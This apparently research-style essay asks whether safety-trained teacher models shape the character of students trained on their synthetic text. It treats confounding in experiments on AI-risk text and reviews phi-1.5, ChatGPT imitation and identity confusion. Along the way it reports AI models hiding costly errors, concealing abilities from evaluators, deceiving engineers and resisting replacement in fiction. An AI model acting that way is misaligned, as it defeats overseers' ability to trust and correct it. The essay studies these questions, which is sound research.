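# Do safety-trained teacher models give the students of their synthetic data an aligned or a misaligned persona?

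## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

Developers of large language models increasingly train new models on synthetic data, which is text that older models wrote. The older model, called the teacher, rewrites web pages, composes articles or answers questions, and the new model, called the student, learns from the output. The teacher is usually a finished chat assistant that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests and behave harmlessly. It is an open question whether that safety training affects the student's character, and whether the effect is good.

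The question matters in practice for experiments on AI-risk text, which means novels, news stories and technical papers about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or escape oversight. Some researchers suspect that training on this text makes language models misbehave. To test this, a researcher needs two models that differ in how much AI-risk text they have read, including a control model that has read none. Web text has to be cleaned before it can be used to train the control model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI and of sinister machines such as HAL 9000 from its web text, and the list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. A researcher could try to avoid this cleaning by having a model write a new corpus about unrelated subjects, such as chemistry, cooking and the Hanseatic League.

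But the model that writes the clean corpus has a character of its own. It hedges in some places and not in others, avoids certain topics, and calls itself a helpful assistant when asked. The researcher meant only to reduce the amount of text about dangerous AI in her control model's training data, but she has also trained the model on a lot of text written by a safety-trained assistant.

### How a model is made, and where a teacher comes in

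Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The developer runs the model over an enormous and varied body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts it until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Midtraining comes next. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define it as an intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, in which the developer mixes specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions with replies into the general text. *OctoThinker* (2025) warns that no definition is widely agreed, and its own includes large-scale synthetic data among the stage's uses.

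The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled character. Given the opening of a pirate story, it carries on as a pirate. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations, and often on pairs of answers with one marked as better. This stage can use much less data than the earlier ones. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining and about 4 billion of conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of answers.

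Safety training is not a large part of post-training. In the same models, it made up 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations and 26,000 of the pairs. Tice and colleagues note that these examples came largely from datasets about misuse, such as requests for dangerous knowledge or toxic text, whereas they were concerned with deception and power-seeking. So "safety-trained" describes what a developer did to a model, which may still not be aligned in every respect. For example, a model can reliably refuse to give bomb recipes without anyone having checked whether it admits its mistakes.

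A teacher's outputs can enter at any of these stages, and they take roughly three forms.

Sometimes the teacher writes whole documents from a prompt. Tice and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, write about 15 million documents on AI behaviour, in forms such as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) treats such textbook-style writing as one of the two main kinds of synthetic pretraining text.

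The other kind is the rephrased web page. The teacher receives an existing page and an instruction to rewrite it, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), the returns on collecting more web text fell quickly, and research organisations have since used large amounts of computing power to build ever larger rephrased corpora. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, built one of 486 billion tokens, using a small instruction-tuned model as the teacher. They did not filter by topic, so the corpus has the same mix of topics as the source pages. A page about a rogue AI presumably becomes a tutorial about a rogue AI. Synthetic text can therefore still contain AI-risk text, and a researcher who wants a corpus without it would have to choose both the source pages and the teacher carefully.

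The third form is chat answers, which are used mostly in post-training. The developer collects a strong model's replies and trains a smaller or cheaper model to produce similar ones, which is called distillation. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of recent model families also distill worked reasoning and records of multi-step tasks.

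Teacher models leave recognisable traces in what they write. Niklaus and colleagues asked several models of similar size to rewrite web pages as mathematics problems. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 opened with the same word, "Problem:", while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. Across four rewriting formats, SmolLM2's students also scored higher than Qwen 3's on an average of twelve benchmarks, 16.55 against 14.49. This is good evidence that the choice of teacher affects the student in some way. But the benchmarks cover areas such as knowledge, reading and reasoning, and none measures how the student behaves towards people, so the result doesn't show whether the teacher affects the student's character.

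### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

The suspicion about AI-risk text is called self-fulfilling misalignment, a term Tice and colleagues credit to Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Turner set out the idea in a March 2025 essay posted under his forum name, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). The argument is that a base model learns what different kinds of speaker tend to say and do. When a developer later tells it to answer as an AI assistant, it predicts how an assistant would act from what it has read about AI systems. On this view, if much of that text shows AI systems lying to their makers, lying will be part of what the model predicts, and therefore part of what it does.

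Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for how likely a base model is to behave well or badly once someone has assigned it a persona. Formally, it is a probability distribution over the model's possible behaviours in that role. To estimate it, one might tell the base model that it is an AI assistant whose operators are about to replace it, sample a thousand responses, and count how often it tries to stop them. The prior depends on the persona as well as the model, so the same base model will have different priors for "an AI assistant" and "a ship's captain". AI-risk text should mostly affect the first.

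Turner worries that training a model on text which says that AI deceives might make the model deceive, but he accepts that a model may know all about deception. Readers of the essay's Alignment Forum copy thought he wanted to keep models from finding out that deception exists, and objected that such ignorance could never last in a capable system. Turner replied that they had misread him. To test his hypothesis, he proposed adding a summary of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on AI risk, to a large body of training text and measuring what happens to the model's picture of itself. One of the objectors later accepted the point for near-term models but doubted that it mattered much, since a far more capable system would rediscover the dangerous strategies by itself.

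This idea is unsettled, and Turner himself has called it still "pretty hypothetical" in the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Tice and colleagues tested it in controlled pretraining experiments, where they added documents written by safety-trained teachers.

### What a teacher might pass on

A teacher model can pass three different things to its student. The first is subject matter, or what the text is about. If the documents describe an AI that sabotages its own shutdown switch, the student is trained on text about sabotage, whoever wrote it. The second is self-description, such as "I'm a harmless assistant and I can't help with that." Such sentences are common in chat answers but should be almost absent from a rephrased page about soil chemistry. The third is conduct, or how the teacher behaves. Some conduct is visible in the text, such as which requests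 the teacher declines or whether it admits that it doesn't know something. Other conduct may not be visible, and in what researchers call subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to that trait.

A document's subject matter can be misaligned even when its author is aligned. If asked for a short story in which an AI deceives its engineers, a safety-trained assistant will normally write one. The story depicts a misaligned AI, but its author is a well-behaved assistant doing what it was asked, possibly adding a moral at the end. A student trained on ten thousand such stories is exposed to both the misaligned character and the well-behaved author's writing.

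### Four parts of an aligned persona

"Persona" here means the character a model plays when it answers. For most chat models the default is an assistant with the properties of being helpful, harmless and honest, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) put it in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They use the word for a cluster of behaviours so tightly linked that prompting one of them tends to bring out the rest. If the links were always tight, a researcher could measure any one behaviour and infer the others. There are reasons to doubt this, so it is safer to split an aligned persona into four parts and measure each:

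- Self-description, or what the model answers when someone asks what it is and what it is like.
- Refusals, or which harmful requests it turns down. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench count how often a model complies.
- Stated values, or what it says matters and which principles it endorses on a questionnaire.
- Actions when something is at stake, for instance when the honest or safe course would cost the model its assigned goal.

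The boundary between the last two is unclear. Many tests describe a dilemma and offer two written options, so a model can choose the good action without having to carry it out. Tests in which the model operates software tools come closer to measuring how it acts.

There is fairly direct evidence that what a model says about itself need not match how it behaves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' self-reports with human ratings of their open-ended answers and concludes that the two are largely unrelated. One explanation it offers is that post-training teaches models to describe themselves coherently without tying those descriptions to what they do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for several traits, individual models showed less of the matching behaviour in concrete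 situations for the statements they endorsed more strongly.

In an invented example, a base model refuses 60 of 100 dangerous requests after ordinary post-training. When it manages a company's accounts and has made an expensive error, it hides the error in 30 of 100 trials. A researcher then repeats the whole process, adding a large amount of a safety-trained teacher's text to the training data. The new student refuses 85 of the 100 requests but still hides the error in 30 of 100 trials. The teacher's text made the student more aligned as measured by refusals, but made no difference on the accounts test.

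Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one version of a teacher to accept risks of human harm for the sake of a goal, then trained students only on its correct answers to science and reasoning questions. One of these students, built on Qwen2.5-7B, chose the harm-avoiding option in 31% of workplace dilemmas, compared with 46% for a student of the unmodified teacher. This drop was statistically significant, but a test of refusals alone would have missed it. The same student complied with slightly fewer of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, 42% against 49%, though this difference is weak evidence because Tang and Yen found no consistent ordering by teacher on the refusal benchmarks.

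### Four possible answers

Few studies have directly tested how an ordinary safety-trained teacher affects a student's persona. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) notes that little research has examined distillation from models whose developers built safety in during pretraining, and that in several recent methods for distilling safety, the teacher is just the student itself with a safety prompt or a similar aid. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained models on documents meant to instil compassion for animals and report that the choice of teacher had substantial downstream effects. This suggests that the teacher may also affect persona, but they studied one particular value rather than the assistant's character as a whole.

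That leaves four possible answers. The teacher may push its student towards the aligned persona, because its careful habits and its statements about being harmless carry over into the text and improve the student's alignment prior. It may push the student towards the misaligned persona, for example if it fills its documents with risk stories or passes on faults that its own safety training never reached. It may pass on only its style, so that the student picks up stock openings, frequent lists and a polite tone while all four parts of the student's persona stay the same. Or the direction may depend on conditions such as the form of the text, the training stage at which it is used, how much of it there is, how closely teacher and student are related, and which of the four parts the researcher measures.

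## How could a teacher's influence hide or imitate an effect of AI-risk text?

If two models have read different amounts of AI-risk text and different amounts of a safety-trained teacher's writing, a difference in their behaviour could come from the subject matter, the teacher, or both.

Statisticians call this problem confounding. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers experiments where people respond to texts, defines confounding features as all the features of a text, other than the one under study, that influence the outcome. Its application uses candidates' biographies, where a researcher studying the effect of one fact has to worry that biographies containing it are also longer, or differ in some other way that affects the reader. For AI-risk text, the feature under study is whether a document describes dangerous AI, and the confounding feature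 is that a safety-trained assistant wrote it.

A researcher with many biographies and many readers can adjust for confounding statistically. This is much harder in pretraining, where a whole corpus produces only one model. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, and they could not afford to repeat training with different random seeds. With so few models, researchers have to choose comparisons in which the teacher's influence cancels out.

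### A simple additive model

Suppose that a model's rate of misbehaviour is a sum of four terms:

misbehaviour rate = baseline + r + t + i

Here r is the effect of AI-risk text and applies only if the training data contain such text. The effect of teacher-written text is t, which applies only if a teacher wrote some of the data. The interaction, i, applies only if the teacher wrote the risk text, and is the amount by which the joint effect differs from r + t. For two medical treatments, *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the interaction as the rate with both treatments, minus the rates with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. The simplest starting point is i = 0, which means the two effects add up.

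The term t covers everything that comes with the teacher's text, including its tidy style, clear explanations and any careful conduct. A student might misbehave less on a written test merely because training on textbook prose made it better at understanding the questions. So a negative t would not by itself show that the teacher had passed on an aligned persona.

The misbehaviour rates in this example are invented. A web-trained model misbehaves in 34% of test scenarios if its developer removes the AI-risk text and in 40% if the developer leaves it in, so the effect of that text, r, is +6 percentage points. Teacher-written text lowers the rate by 8 points, so its effect, t, is −8 points.

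### Imitation and hiding

Suppose first that a researcher trains her control model entirely on a teacher's writing about harmless subjects such as cooking. With no risk text in its data, the control model misbehaves at a rate of 34 − 8 = 26%, while the ordinary web model misbehaves at 40%. She attributes the whole 14-point gap to risk text, but risk text accounts for only 6 points, and the teacher's influence accounts for the other 8.

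It would be worse if risk text had no effect (r = 0). The web model would score 34% and the control model 26%, so the researcher would still report that risk text raises misbehaviour by 8 points, even though the teacher's influence caused the whole difference.

Another researcher keeps the ordinary web corpus, whose model scores 40%, and adds documents about misaligned AI written by a safety-trained teacher. If the added risk text raises the rate by 6 points and the teacher's writing lowers it by 8, the new model scores 40 + 6 − 8 = 38%. Risk text then seems to make models slightly better behaved, although its real effect is harmful. If t had been −6, the two effects would have cancelled, and he would have reported that risk text makes no difference. Tice and colleagues found a drop of this kind after post-training (27% compared with 35%), though a teacher's influence is only one possible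 explanation.

Matched neutral documents solve the problem in this simple model. The same teacher writes the same number of documents, in the same forms and at the same length, about subjects unrelated to AI risk. The researcher adds them to the ordinary web corpus and trains another model, which scores 40 − 8 = 32%. Both new models were trained on the same amount of the teacher's writing, so the difference between them, 38 − 32 = 6 points, is the true effect of the AI-risk text.

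### Why the sign of t matters

A teacher might also make its students worse. If t is +8 instead of −8, the synthetic control model scores 34 + 8 = 42%, above the web model's 40%, so risk text appears to do no harm. The web model with added risk documents scores 40 + 6 + 8 = 54%, so risk text appears to raise misbehaviour by 14 points.

| Comparison | True effect of risk text | Apparent effect if t = −8 | Apparent effect if t = +8 |
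|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web model minus synthetic control | +6 | 40 − 26 = +14 | 40 − 42 = −2 |
| The same, if risk text has no effect | 0 | 34 − 26 = +8 | 34 − 42 = −8 |
| Web model with added risk documents minus ordinary web model | +6 | 38 − 40 = −2 | 54 − 40 = +14 |
| Added risk documents minus matched neutral documents | +6 | 38 − 32 = +6 | 54 − 48 = +6 |

Comparing with a synthetic control measures the effect of risk text minus the teacher's influence, because only the control was trained on the teacher's text. Adding risk documents to a web corpus measures the sum of the two. A protective teacher therefore exaggerates the effect of risk text in the first design and hides it in the second, and a harmful teacher does the reverse.

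A researcher needs to know the sign of t to tell whether a flawed comparison gives a result that is too high or too low. If she knew the teacher was protective, for example, she could treat the 14-point gap as an upper limit on the effect of risk text.

Averaging the results of the two flawed designs, r − t and r + t, gives r only if t is the same in both experiments. It is the same in the example, where 14 and −2 average to 6, but it probably isn't in practice. A teacher wrote the synthetic control's entire corpus, whereas added documents may be a small share of the data. They were about 1% in Tice and colleagues' models.

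### When misbehaviour is already rare

A very protective teacher can hide the effect of risk text even when a researcher compares that text with matched neutral documents. Suppose the teacher's writing reduces the student's rate of misbehaviour to 3%. Risk text might still push the student towards misbehaving as strongly as before, but the rate would barely rise.

The usual way to make this precise is with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of misbehaving. The odds are the probability of misbehaving divided by the probability of not misbehaving. A rate of 40% gives odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and log-odds of −0.41. If risk text raises the log-odds by 0.5, they become 0.09, and the rate rises by 12 points to about 52%. A rate of 3% has log-odds of −3.48. The same increase takes them to −2.98, and the rate rises by only 2 points to about 5%.

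With 200 test scenarios, the first shift would raise the number of misbehaviours from 80 to about 105, which a researcher would probably notice. The second would raise it from 6 to about 10, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

This is a floor effect, and the same problem at the top of a scale is a ceiling effect. *Measuring forgetting*, a review of memory research, warns that both make comparisons between groups less sensitive, and suggests piloting a test and adjusting its difficulty. For language models, that would mean choosing scenarios in which the control model misbehaves fairly often. Several of the base models that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option less than 5% of the time, so the test had little room to show differences between them.

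A null result near the floor is not evidence of a hidden effect either. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* describes a similar dispute in psychology. A 2008 study reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words about cleanliness, but a replication found no difference. One critic blamed a ceiling effect, because many participants in the replication had given the maximum rating. Other researchers analysed the data from both studies and concluded that the ceiling could not explain the failure to replicate. A researcher who suspects a floor effect in a language model should run a test on which scores have room to fall before claiming that risk text had an effect.

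### Points or log-odds?

The floor example also shows a weakness in the additive model, which is that whether two effects add up depends on how they are measured. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) cover this problem in their tutorial on interaction for epidemiologists. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The increase is 5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on a scale of differences. But the treatment doubles the outcome in the first group and raises it by only a third in the second, so there is an interaction on a scale of ratios.

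In the worked example, the choice of scale hardly matters. Risk text raises the rate from 34% to 40% without the teacher and from 26% to 32% with a protective teacher. Both increases are 6 points, or 0.26 and 0.29 in log-odds. But at a baseline of 3%, a rise of 6 points would triple the rate and increase the log-odds by 1.16. The same amount of risk text seems unlikely to influence a model so much more just because the model already behaved well. The additive model is therefore a reasonable approximation for rates in the middle of the range but a poor one near zero.

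Log-odds can also mislead when a benchmark averages over many kinds of scenario, as most do. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and 90% of the time in the other half, and risk text raises the log-odds by 0.5 in each. The two rates rise to about 15% and 94%, and the average rises from 50% to about 55%, so the log-odds of the average rise by only 0.18. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* discusses this property of odds ratios, which can change when a researcher adjusts for another variable even if, as here, there is no confounding. A teacher that made its student much safer in only some scenarios could therefore change the apparent effect of risk text on the log-odds scale without changing the text's effect in any single scenario.

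Neither scale is correct in general. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guideline, notes that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism, and there is no obvious reason to expect language models to differ. The practical answer is to publish every model's misbehaviour rate, ideally for each kind of scenario, so that readers can do the calculation on either scale. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, complain that papers often give too little information for this.

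### Does the teacher write about danger as it writes about cookery?

So far we have assumed that the interaction i is zero, meaning that the teacher's writing has the same influence whatever its topic. The comparison with matched neutral documents depends on this assumption, but there are reasons to doubt it. A safety-trained assistant has little reason to moralise when it writes about a neutral topic such as soup, but when it describes an AI that deceives its engineers, it may add warnings, condemn the deception, or end with the engineers installing better safeguards. The risk documents would then contain more of the teacher's caution than the neutral documents do.

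Suppose these additions lower the misbehaviour rate by another 3 points, so i = −3. The model with added risk documents then scores 40 + 6 − 8 − 3 = 35%, while the model with neutral documents still scores 32%. The difference is now 3 points, half of the true effect, and with i = −6 it would disappear. The matched comparison measures r + i, which equals r only if the teacher treats both subjects alike.

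Some of the documents printed by Tice and colleagues contain cautionary material that their prompt did not request. The prompt told the teacher to explain why an AI took a certain action and why it would not take the alternative. One sample, a textbook chapter about an AI that hides its abilities from evaluators, has the subtitle "A Cautionary Case Study" and includes a statement that its goal is not to endorse deception. Another, a research paper about a lying AI monitor, includes a promise of mitigation strategies.

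This evidence is weak. There are only a handful of samples, too few to show how common the warnings are. The warnings may also come from the genre, since an AI safety textbook would probably contain them even if a person had written it. By contrast, in a science fiction sample from the same set, an AI called Nysa conceals her abilities, and the narrator describes her reasoning with some sympathy and no reproach.

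Broader evidence suggests that chat models write bad characters differently from good ones. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a range of leading chat models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other language models scored how faithful each performance was to the character's description. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the decline between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. Among villains, hypocrisy and deceit lowered the scores most.

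When the models failed, they often replaced subtle manipulation with crude aggression. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with threats for a scene in which a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. If teachers do the same in training documents, they weaken the risk text, because a student that reads about an AI shouting at its engineers may learn little about quiet deception. This would also make i negative, even if the text contained no disclaimers.

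Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but they did not compare the models with versions that lacked it, and villains may just be harder to play. They also studied role-play rather than documents for pretraining. Villain scores varied a good deal between models, from 2.33 for Qwen3-Max to 2.96 for GLM-4.6, so the size of the interaction could well depend on the choice of teacher.

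The interaction could also be positive. A teacher prompted to explain fully why an AI chose to deceive may write a more coherent case for deception than most web pages do. If i = +3, the risk documents would give 41%, and the matched comparison would show an effect of 9 points instead of 6. No one seems to have measured whether this happens.

Whether r + i is the right quantity to measure depends on the researcher's question. It is right for a developer who plans to train on synthetic stories about rogue AI, because a teacher will write those stories too. But if a developer is deciding whether to remove novels and news reports from web data, r + i is the wrong quantity, because people wrote most of that text.

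Researchers could partly address this by inspecting the documents before training, counting the warnings in each set, and rewriting the documents that contain them. This would not catch villains that the teacher has made milder, or any difference that a reader can't see. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for cases where the feature under study is entangled with other features of machine-written text, but the method is for social science experiments, where researchers can collect responses to many texts.

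In the example, the researcher has rates of 40% for the ordinary web model, 32% with neutral documents and 35% with risk documents. She can't separate r from i using only these three rates. She would also need the rate for a model trained on the web corpus with the same amount of extra risk text written by people. In the example that rate would be 46%, so the interaction would be 35 − 46 − 32 + 40 = −3.

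## What do students pick up from the visible content of a safety-trained teacher's text?

In the additive model, t covers every effect that a teacher's text has on its student. Some of that effect must come from the text's visible content, such as a refusal, a warning or the ending of a story. This could happen in at least five ways, illustrated here with invented examples.

A teacher's refusals limit what the student learns. If a researcher orders 10,000 chemistry tutorials and the teacher refuses the 40 that deal with nerve agents, or keeps them too vague to be useful, the student learns less about nerve agents. This makes the student less able to help a poisoner but doesn't teach it to refuse, so it may well try to help if asked.

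Students learn to associate disclaimers and moral endings with the topics they accompany. If every article about an AI that lies to its auditors ends with a paragraph on why honesty matters, the student learns to predict that paragraph. It may also learn to predict disapproval wherever AI and deception come up together.

The teacher's fiction could matter more, because it shows an AI making a choice. Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a ship's computer whose captain wants to replace it. A thriller writer would probably have the computer resist, perhaps by sealing the airlock. A safety-trained assistant might have it raise its concerns, lose the argument and help to install its successor. If the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is right, training on thousands of stories with the second ending should improve the student's alignment prior for AI characters.

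The last two routes work mainly through chat answers. One is the first-person statement, such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." The other is the demonstrated refusal, where a user asks for a phishing email and the assistant politely declines. In both cases, the student doesn't have to infer anything about AI characters, because the developer trains it to produce the same kind of words in its own answers.

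How much of this a student picks up depends on the teacher, even when the instructions are the same. In their animal-compassion experiments, Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave three models identical document templates and trained a student on each model's output. On a test of compassionate reasoning, the student of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for the student of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for the student of Grok-4-Fast. They trained only one student per teacher, and they suggest that a model built to follow a broad range of instructions may write better documents of this kind. If so, that could explain the gap without any difference in the teachers' characters.

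### A model raised on textbooks

Microsoft's phi-1.5 was an early attempt to pretrain a model almost entirely on a teacher's prose. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on a dataset of about 30 billion tokens. About 20 billion of these were new textbook-like text on 20,000 topics, including science, daily activities and theory of mind (the understanding that other people have their own beliefs and feelings). The rest was the training data of an earlier coding model, which included 6 billion tokens of filtered code, the only part of the dataset that no language model had written.

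The student had no post-training, so its behaviour on safety tests came from this pretraining data. The teacher had probably been through safety training, but this is an inference from its ability to write textbooks in 2023. The report's description of the data mentions only "existing" language models.

Li and colleagues wrote 86 prompts to probe for toxic and biased output and graded the completions by hand. They ran the same prompts on two larger models trained on web text, Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B. The report states only that each of these two models passed fewer than 20 prompts, and subtraction gives 19.

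| Model | Passed | Failed | Did not understand | Failures among prompts understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 47 | 34 | 4 | 42% |
| Llama2-7B | 19 | 54 | 13 | 74% |
| Falcon-7B | 19 | 50 | 17 | 72% |

(The counts for phi-1.5 add up to 85, so one prompt is missing.) The last column matters because a model can avoid failing by producing nonsense. The web models did that more often, but phi-1.5 still did much better on the prompts that each model understood. It failed on two in five of the prompts it understood, though, which is a poor record for a careful assistant.

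In another prompt, which is directly relevant to AI-risk text, the model has to continue a sentence in which an AI has just become self-aware after years of taking human directives and is about to say what it would do first. Falcon-7B wrote that the AI would "try to kill all of them" and then repeated itself. Phi-1.5 wrote that the AI would try to understand the motivations behind the directives. It then explained theory of mind, described a directive that seemed harmless but ended up hurting someone, and finished with a paragraph beginning "In conclusion".

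Li and colleagues present the contrast as textbook material taking the place of science-fiction tropes, but they chose the prompt as an illustration and printed only one completion per model. Llama2-7B was also trained on web data, yet it continued that it would try to figure out what it was, and made no threats. So even these three completions don't divide neatly into violent ones from web-trained models and a peaceful one from the textbook-trained model.

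The phi-1.5 completion could also have a more mundane explanation, since the model's training data covered theory of mind. A model trained on many lessons about a subject may continue a vaguely related sentence with another such lesson, and the result would look thoughtful whether or not the model had learned anything about how AI systems behave.

The comparison is also confounded. The textbooks replaced the web text, so phi-1.5's lower toxicity relative to Falcon-7B could come from the textbooks it was trained on or from the absence of web text. In the additive model, comparing a web model with a synthetic control measures r − t, but here r also includes all the other unpleasant content on the web. The report's abstract attributes the lower toxicity to the absence of web data, while a later section attributes it to the textbook-like data.

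Microsoft had already built models that could help to separate the two. Phi-1.5-web-only had the same architecture as phi-1.5 and learned from filtered web text and code, with no synthetic data. Phi-1.5-web learned from a mixture of roughly 40% web text, 40% synthetic text and 20% code. If phi-1.5-web had passed many more of the 86 prompts than phi-1.5-web-only, that would have suggested that the teacher's text helps even when web text is present. The report compares these variants on reasoning and coding benchmarks, but it gives results on the 86 prompts only for phi-1.5, Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B.

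### Students of ChatGPT

Chat answers show a teacher's safety training more directly, because the student trains on the refusals themselves. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned open base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations that users had shared online, most of them with ChatGPT. The full set held about 150 million tokens. Like the phi-1.5 work, this experiment is old and its models are weak by current standards, but later work rarely reports in such detail what a student picks up from its teacher.

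The students soon wrote like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA (an open model from Meta) also gave a list 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's text, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT to the same question was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%.

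The students also picked up safety habits. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive continuations, they produced less toxic text than their base models. Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the students having learned to abstain as ChatGPT does, and conclude that a developer can get this behaviour from a teacher without paying people to write safety data.

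The students did not pick up ChatGPT's factual knowledge from the conversations. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 17% of questions correctly before training on the conversations and 10% afterwards. The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%, and ChatGPT scored 31%. When the researchers instead trained the two models on 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote in the style of this test, their scores rose to 22% and 27%, so the broad conversational data caused the problem rather than learning from a teacher as such.

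The two results suggest that tone and abstention are easier to copy than knowledge. ChatGPT had a fair amount of knowledge behind its confident manner. The students adopted the manner without the knowledge, yet crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. "Aligned" is too coarse a word for what the students acquired, because a model that swears less is more harmless, but if it also bluffs more, it is less honest.

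The experiment lacks an important control, which is a student trained on courteous human-written answers. The baseline was a raw base model, which had never learned to answer questions politely. A student of human-written answers might also have become less toxic, and in that case the assistant format rather than ChatGPT's safety training would explain the drop in toxicity.

### Students that give another model's name

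Models sometimes identify themselves as another company's product when asked what they are. This is the most noticeable sign that a student may have picked up its teacher's self-description, and several people have tried to measure how often it happens.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked 27 models 77 questions about identity and found confusion in seven. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 more recent models with indirect questions, such as what a plaque in a future museum would say about the model's developer. Depending on the model, an AI judge found direct false claims in 0% to 82% of conversations, with the highest rate for MiniMax-M2.5. Most of the confused models named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

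Plainer questions produce lower rates. According to the forum post *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 38 of 102 models named a different model at least once without being prompted to. In another post, *who do llms self identify as*, the share was about 60%, but the median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers. Many models therefore misidentify themselves occasionally, and a handful do so often.

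Li, Zhuang and colleagues argue that when a model gives the wrong name for itself, the cause is hallucination rather than distillation. They compared the confused models' answers on measures such as how often each part of speech occurred, and found clear differences. This test can show that one product isn't another with a new label, but it can't rule out that a student learned from some of a teacher's answers and a great deal of other text. Such a student could easily differ from its teacher in its use of nouns and verbs.

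Krishna and Jain lean towards distillation as the explanation but call their results correlative. That caution is justified, because their prompts invite role-play and they found their AI judge inconsistent about which false claims were direct. Developers can also train models to stop making these claims. Kimi's rate fell from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, but that drop doesn't show whether K2.6 learned less from other companies' models.

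The LessWrong post *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes a controlled experiment that gives a better idea of the mechanism. The experimenters had several chat models answer 1,000 everyday prompts, removed every item that mentioned a model, a developer or AI, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. The prompts came with human-written answers, which served as the control.

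The base version of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of its answers to identity questions after training on human answers, and in 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. Training on answers from GPT-4o raised the rate at which it claimed to be GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect as teachers.

No first-person statements about being Claude remained in the data, so the student must have learned the name elsewhere. The experimenters think it came from pretraining. A base model trained on enough of Claude's answers from the web would learn to associate their style with the name Claude. Fine-tuning on text in that style would then lead the student to adopt Claude's character over the others it learned in pretraining.

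To test this, they had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in broken "caveman" English without formatting. For two of three students, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its 66 percentage points, so something in the substance of the answers must have mattered there. The experiment used one training run per condition and 22 identity questions, which is enough to detect a gap of 50 points but not small ones.

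This adds a sixth visible route to the five above. A teacher's style can act as a label for a character that the student has already learned. If that character is a well-behaved assistant, the student might also adopt its good conduct. Mundane synthetic data would then be an easy way to improve the student's alignment prior.

So far there is only weak evidence that students adopt a teacher's behavior along with its name. The experimenters asked 20 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China to a Qwen model whose rate of claiming to be Claude had risen from 4.0% to 40.3%. The model kept Qwen's positions. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, whereas its teacher hedged every time.

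Another LessWrong post, *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, tests how models' behaviour changes when a line in the system prompt tells them they are Claude, with no change to their training data. It focuses mainly on GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that, according to users, had called themselves Claude.

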